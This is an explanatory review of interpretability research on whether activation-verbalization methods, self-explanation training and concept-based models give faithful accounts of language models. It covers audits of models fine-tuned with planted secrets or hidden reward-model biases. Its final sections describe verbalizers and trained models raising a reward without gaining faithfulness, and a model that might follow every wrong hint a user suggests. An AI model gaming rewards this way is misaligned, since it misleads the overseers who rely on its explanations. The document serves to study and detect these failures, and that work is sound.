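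In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran this control on six sets of questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly on average from the text alone. LIT, a method that trains a model to answer questions about activations, also scored 64%, and Patchscopes, which needs no training, scored 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text alone scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. LIT scored significantly higher than the text alone on two of the six sets with Llama, both about athletes, so activations may sometimes help. But high scores on these questions are not evidence that a method reads more than the input.

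They also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then answered questions from the rebuilt text. This worked about as well as LIT on most of the six sets. In another experiment, they gave the describing model knowledge that the target model lacked, and it often answered from its own knowledge.

Planted facts can rule out both problems, but they don't always. In the Taboo task, the prompt doesn't contain the secret word, and the oracle comes from the original model, which never learned it. A correct answer must therefore come from the activations, unless it is a lucky guess. The coded instructions are a weaker test because they are in the prompt, where a model that can decode base64 could read them.

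A text-only control is not enough for the NLA in the audit, because its starting weights could already contain information about the documents. A better control would give it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same prompts. If its texts still mentioned reward-model biases, that information would be coming from the NLA. Some evidence already suggests that the activations matter. NLAs for a later layer often mentioned single biases but never reward models, which would be odd if the starting weights were enough. The mentions were also most common at the token that marks the start of the model's turn.

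### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a single topic can shift its activations towards that topic even on unrelated inputs. An explanation method may then find the planted fact easily, even if it would miss something the model learned during ordinary training.

The usual control is to mix ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data. These conversations made up 90% of the data for the Taboo and gender models that Karvonen and colleagues used, and half the data for the two sets of Taboo models that Torrielli and colleagues trained. The oracles still found many of the secret words, so their success doesn't depend on purely narrow fine-tuning.

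Mixing in other data can also weaken the planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad advice, such as risky financial tips, which sometimes makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. When they replaced half of the data with ordinary conversations, only one of the six still did this. The other five were no longer of much use for testing whether a method can find broader misbehaviour.

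Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the tokens most informative about what fine-tuning had changed came before the user's message. The activations there don't depend on what the user writes next, so they can't reflect how the model handles a particular request. A method that reads a secret at those tokens has detected a standing change in the model, which is useful to an auditor who also has the original model but doesn't show that the method can explain an individual answer. Testing the method separately on tokens where the model is using the fact, such as the hints in Taboo, would show how much of its success depends on the standing change.

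### From planted facts to natural ones

Success on planted facts may not carry over to facts a model learned naturally, and no control fully rules this out because nobody has a complete record of what a model learned naturally. Varying the planted facts helps. AuditBench uses 14 kinds, so a method that works on only one will do badly overall. Sheshadri and colleagues also observed a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool that does well by itself may not help an automated auditor that uses it.

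Researchers often use the planted fact to set up the method as well as to test it. Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer for their oracle by its accuracy on the task. For Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% with those from halfway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed their NLA at the layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. With an unknown objective, an auditor would have to guess the layer or try several. A fairer test would choose the layer and the question using one set of planted facts, then measure success on facts of a different kind.

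The evidence from ordinary behaviour is less encouraging. Torrielli and colleagues cite a study of oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too general to check. *Would This Change Your Answer?* found that neither oracles nor NLAs helped predict the effect of editing a prompt.

The closest natural equivalent to a planted fact is a fault that leaves a record outside the model. For example, Anthropic found untranslated answers in its training data after the NLA texts pointed to Russian. Developers could collect such cases and hide the cause from whoever runs the explanation method. They would have to include cases where the record showed a different cause from the one the method suggested, because they can't calculate a success rate from successes alone.

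## Training models and explainers to be more faithful

Researchers can train a model or an explainer until its explanations score better on a test of faithfulness. But training favors whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the explanations more faithful, so a test that is informative about an ordinary model may be much less informative about one trained to pass it.

### Three routes

Researchers usually either explain a finished model from outside or restrict a model's design so that the explanation is part of it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues that these two established approaches have produced few reliably faithful explanations, and proposes three others that all make faithfulness an aim of training.

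One approach is to make faithfulness easy to measure. Madsen and colleagues describe work in which researchers trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to treat missing words as ordinary input, which addressed the problem of unnatural inputs spoiling deletion tests. The researchers could then score any highlight without retraining the model, and search for the one with the best score, without making the model less accurate. The method relies on a special mask token, so it may be hard to extend to models that generate text from left to right.

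Researchers can also train a model to suit an explanation method. Early systems trained a predictor and an explainer together, but the explainer often learned to encode the prediction, like the selector that relies on "Iran" but passes on "disappointed". Training the two separately prevents this, but the explainer can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, which are often the ones people most want explained. Madsen and colleagues prefer to use a simple, fixed explanation algorithm and train only the predictor to suit it.

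The remaining approach is to train models to explain themselves. A model has access to its own weights and activations, but users have to trust two opaque processes instead of one. Madsen and colleagues suspect that a model can't give faithful self-explanations in general unless it can predict its own behaviour. They cite a 2022 study from Anthropic in which models needed extra training to predict whether they knew an answer, and the skill didn't carry over to other subjects.

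### Rewarding a model for mentioning what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the counterfactual test into a reward:

1. The model answers a question with and without an insertion. The insertion is either a random word or a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C".
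2. The model explains its answer to the altered question.
3. The explanation earns a reward of $r = \mathbf{1}\{M = I\}$. Here $I$ is 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions it. The reward is therefore 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded explanations more likely.

The insertion had changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentions it scores only 0.5 on average. Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets, then tested them on new questions from those datasets and on two other datasets. The table gives the phi-CCT, the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it.

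| Trained and tested on | Model | Same datasets, before and after | Other datasets, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Llama | 0.05 to 0.54 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
| Random words | Qwen | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Hints | Llama | 0.04 to 0.66 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Hints | Qwen | 0.06 to 0.61 | 0.05 to 0.69 |

The ability generalized to other datasets only for hints, although Cheah and colleagues conclude that it generalizes overall. With random words, scores on other datasets stayed close to zero. Training on one kind of insertion also helped little with the other. Cheah and colleagues highlight a score of 0.178 for Llama as transfer from random words to hints, but their results table lists it under transfer from hints to random words.

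The success with hints may have a simple explanation. The model writes its explanation after its answer, so it can see whether the answer matches the hint. Suppose it mentions the hint whenever they match. With invented numbers for 100 questions, the result could be:

| | Answer matches the hint (mentioned) | Answer doesn't match (not mentioned) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint changed the answer** | 50 | 0 |
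| **Hint didn't change the answer** | 10 | 40 |

The 10 are questions that the model would have got wrong in the same way without the hint. The correlation is

$\phi = \dfrac{50 \times 40 - 0 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 60 \times 40}} \approx 0.82$

which is higher than either trained model achieved. The rule uses only the prompt and the answer, so another model could follow it equally well with no information about how the first one worked. Random words offer no such clue, which would explain why training on them transferred so poorly. To test this, researchers could use only questions where the answer matches the hint, half of which the model had already answered that way without it. The rule would then score no better than chance.

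An explanation can also earn the reward by mentioning the inserted word, even if it doesn't present the word as a cause. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the inserted word is "tutorially". Llama's explanation says Remy won't worry about whether the directions are "organized in a tutorially fashion". It earned the full reward, although it only repeats part of an answer option and doesn't say the word made a difference.

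Cheah and colleagues didn't measure whether training made the models less accurate or their explanations less plausible. The explanations became shorter, especially when they left the insertion out, but they didn't copy noticeably more of the prompt. The training labels for whether an insertion mattered came from the model as it was before training, so some of the gain may come from changes in the model's answers rather than better explanations.

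Updating the labels during training would remove this problem but create a new one. A model could earn the full reward by following every hint and then mentioning it. Its explanations would be accurate, but it would accept any wrong answer a user suggested. Measuring accuracy on questions with misleading hints would reveal this.

### Training a model to keep facts readable

Dingeto trains the explained model instead of the verbalizer that describes it. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers, or heads, that read the model's activations during training and predict chosen facts about the text:

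$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and $w$ sets the weight given to the heads. To lower the second term, the model has to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. A model and its heads might adapt to each other, so Dingeto measured the results with newly trained probes.

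The first experiments used the same artificial stories and marketplace scenes as the earlier tests that found private codes. Each story is a template filled in with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the object but before the activity, so the activation could not contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA for an ordinary model placed her at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction depended on both false words. The NLA for the RECAP model correctly mentioned the forest and the compass. It still made up an ending, but changing the ending did not affect the reconstruction.

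In all five runs, across both scenarios, new probes could read the chosen facts perfectly. The NLAs stated these facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

Dingeto then continued the training of Pythia-160M, with heads for 64 chosen words.

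| | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| How well new probes detect the chosen words (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words stated by the NLA that are in the text | 6% | 44% |
| Words in the text that the NLA states | 7% | 29% |

Loss increased by 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, meaning the model assigned 13% to 18% less probability to the correct token. Words without a head became no easier to read.

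Even with RECAP, more than half of the NLA's statements were false, so a probe remained the better way to read the chosen words. Dingeto also used a program to replace true words in the NLA's texts with the false ones that harmed the reconstruction least. These replacements lowered the reconstruction score only about an eighth as much as random false words did. A probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

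The benefit also fades if training continues without the heads. Within 250 steps, the AUC fell from above 0.98 to about 0.84, and after 2,000 steps it was close to the ordinary model's. Using the heads at every tenth step kept it between 0.85 and 0.90.

RECAP makes it easier to check claims about an activation, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. Dingeto found that replacing the activation hardly changed the model's behaviour.

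### Rewarding an NLA for facts that check out

In an informal experiment posted on a forum, a researcher instead changed the verbalizer's reward in an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B. Before the change, about 90% of the NLA's specific claims had no support in the input. The new reward includes a fact-checking score, the share of names, numbers and similar details in the NLA's text that also occur in the input. If the text mentions "Jake" and "17" but the input contains only "Jake", the score is 0.5.

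Over 800 further training steps, the fact-checking score rose from 0.12 to 0.42 on new data, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. A panel of ten language models preferred the new texts 84% of the time. More training on reconstruction alone had raised the FVE from 0.19 to 0.41, but a similar panel showed no clear preference for the resulting texts. So a verbalizer can apparently make fewer false claims without losing the information that the reconstructor needs.

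The false details contributed to the FVE. Replacing them all with others of the same kind lowered it by 0.22, while rewriting the topic and style lowered it by only 0.07. Dingeto found that changing one claim at a time in another NLA's text rarely matters. The apparent conflict may arise because several inaccurate details together convey information that no single one does.

The experiment used only one model, and exact string matching is a crude way to check facts because it doesn't match "a dozen" in the explanation to "12" in the input. The score is also a proportion, so deleting false details can raise it without adding any true ones. An NLA text with one correct name out of eight scores 0.125, and deleting six of the wrong names raises this to 0.5.

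More seriously, the score counts anything absent from the input as false. For example, training on it would make the verbalizer less likely to mention the rabbit in the carrot couplet, even though a model's plans are among the most useful things an NLA can report. The resulting texts could be more accurate about the input but less informative about the model.

### Models built around readable concepts

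Guide Labs has built interpretability into a much larger model. Its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents the 8-billion-parameter model as the first that lets users trace every output token to the input, to understandable concepts and to training data. According to the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an automatic system labeled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, from broad themes such as sports to narrow technical topics. During training, the model learned to represent these concepts between its last ordinary layer and its output step.

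The output step is linear, so the score $\ell_y$ of each possible output token $y$ splits exactly into a sum:

$\ell_y = \displaystyle\sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part no concept accounts for. Guide Labs adds on its software page that the representation contains an "unknown" part and a small correction alongside the known concepts.

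By the company's own measurements, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and larger versions predict concepts more accurately and rely more on them. These results don't settle whether the concepts are what the model really uses.

The exact sum guarantees that removing a concept at the output step changes the score by the stated amount, but not that the concept's label is right. The technical report calls accuracy about a concept's effect causal faithfulness, and accuracy of its human description semantic faithfulness. For example, a concept labeled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The stated contribution would still be correct, but a reader would misunderstand what had influenced the answer.

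The sum also doesn't show why a concept became active. In the Spielberg example, the director's name could cause the earlier layers to activate a concept labeled "praise". Removing "praise" would change the answer, so the explanation would pass an intervention test, but it would omit the name. Steerling-8B can also measure the effect of masking each input word, which might reveal the name. Readers would need both kinds of explanation.

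A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training the concepts to match human labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The exact sum means that an active concept does contribute to the output, which partly addresses the objection. But the concept's contribution could be very small compared with that of the unlabeled part.

### An independent test of Steerling-8B

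In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the concepts could correct the model's mistakes. They gave the model 400 short case descriptions and asked it to identify patients who needed urgent care. For each case, they changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard. The table covers the 200 cases written by a physician, in which the model had missed 85 hazards and detected 47.

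| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from correct detections | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The hazard concepts did no better than random ones. Strengthening them also had almost the same effect as removing them, which shouldn't happen if they drive the model's recognition of hazards.

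Basu and colleagues think the concepts contribute very little, because 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01. This is weak evidence because the model is designed to use only a few concepts at once, and the other 0.08% of 33,732 concepts would still be about 27 at a time. The relevant measurement is how much of each output score comes from the labeled concepts.

The task was also a poor fit for the model. Steerling-8B detected 35% of the hazards but also flagged 30% of the harmless cases, so it was hardly better than guessing. The model may have had little knowledge of hazards for its concepts to express. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that the model was not trained to follow instructions. The paper's demonstrations inject concepts only at positions where the model has not yet chosen a word, and a different procedure could give worse results.

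The result shows that readable concepts don't automatically give users control over a model's decisions, but it doesn't refute the company's claims. A fairer test would use a task the model does well and compare the effect of removing labeled concepts with the effect of random changes of the same size.

### When only the metric improves

Dingeto observed a reward rising without any gain in what it was supposed to measure. The reward scored text clause by clause and was meant to make a verbalizer write more claims that the reconstruction depends on. Two training methods raised the reward, but the verbalizer mainly learned to structure its sentences differently. In a separate audit of individual claims, the reconstruction depended on 2.1% of them before training and on 2.5% and 2.0% after training with the two methods, differences well within the margin of error.

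Suppose, for example, that an NLA text makes eight claims in eight sentences, the reconstruction depends on only one claim, and the reward is the share of sentences that affect the reconstruction. The reward is then 12.5%. If the verbalizer merges the claims into two sentences of four claims each, one of the two sentences affects the reconstruction and the reward rises to 50%, even though the text makes the same eight claims and seven of them still have no effect.

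Training can also change the explained model in an unhelpful way. When Dingeto trained a model's activations to be closer to their own reconstructions, the model lost information that probes could previously read. The match improved because the activations contained less information to reconstruct.

Detecting such failures requires tests that the training didn't reward. The tests depend on what else could have raised the score:

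| What training rewards | How the score could rise without more faithfulness | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a hint only if it changed the answer | Mentioning every hint that matches the answer | Questions where the model gave the hinted answer before seeing the hint |
| Details that occur in the input | Making fewer claims, or leaving out plans | Counting the true details, and checking planted secrets that aren't in the input |
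| Facts that a head can read | Always guessing the commoner answer, or storing facts that the model doesn't use | New probes, and changing the stored fact to see whether the output changes |
| Concepts that match human labels | Hiding other information in a concept | Trying to predict gender, for example, from the "sports" concept alone |

Researchers should test on kinds of causes that were left out of training. For example, they could train with random words and hints, then test with an applicant's gender or a planted shortcut. Testing on new questions with the same kinds of causes is not enough, as Llama's results with random words show.

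Researchers also have to avoid using the held-out test to choose between trained versions of a model or explainer. If they try many versions, one may pass by luck, so they need to check the chosen version with a kind of test they did not use to choose it.
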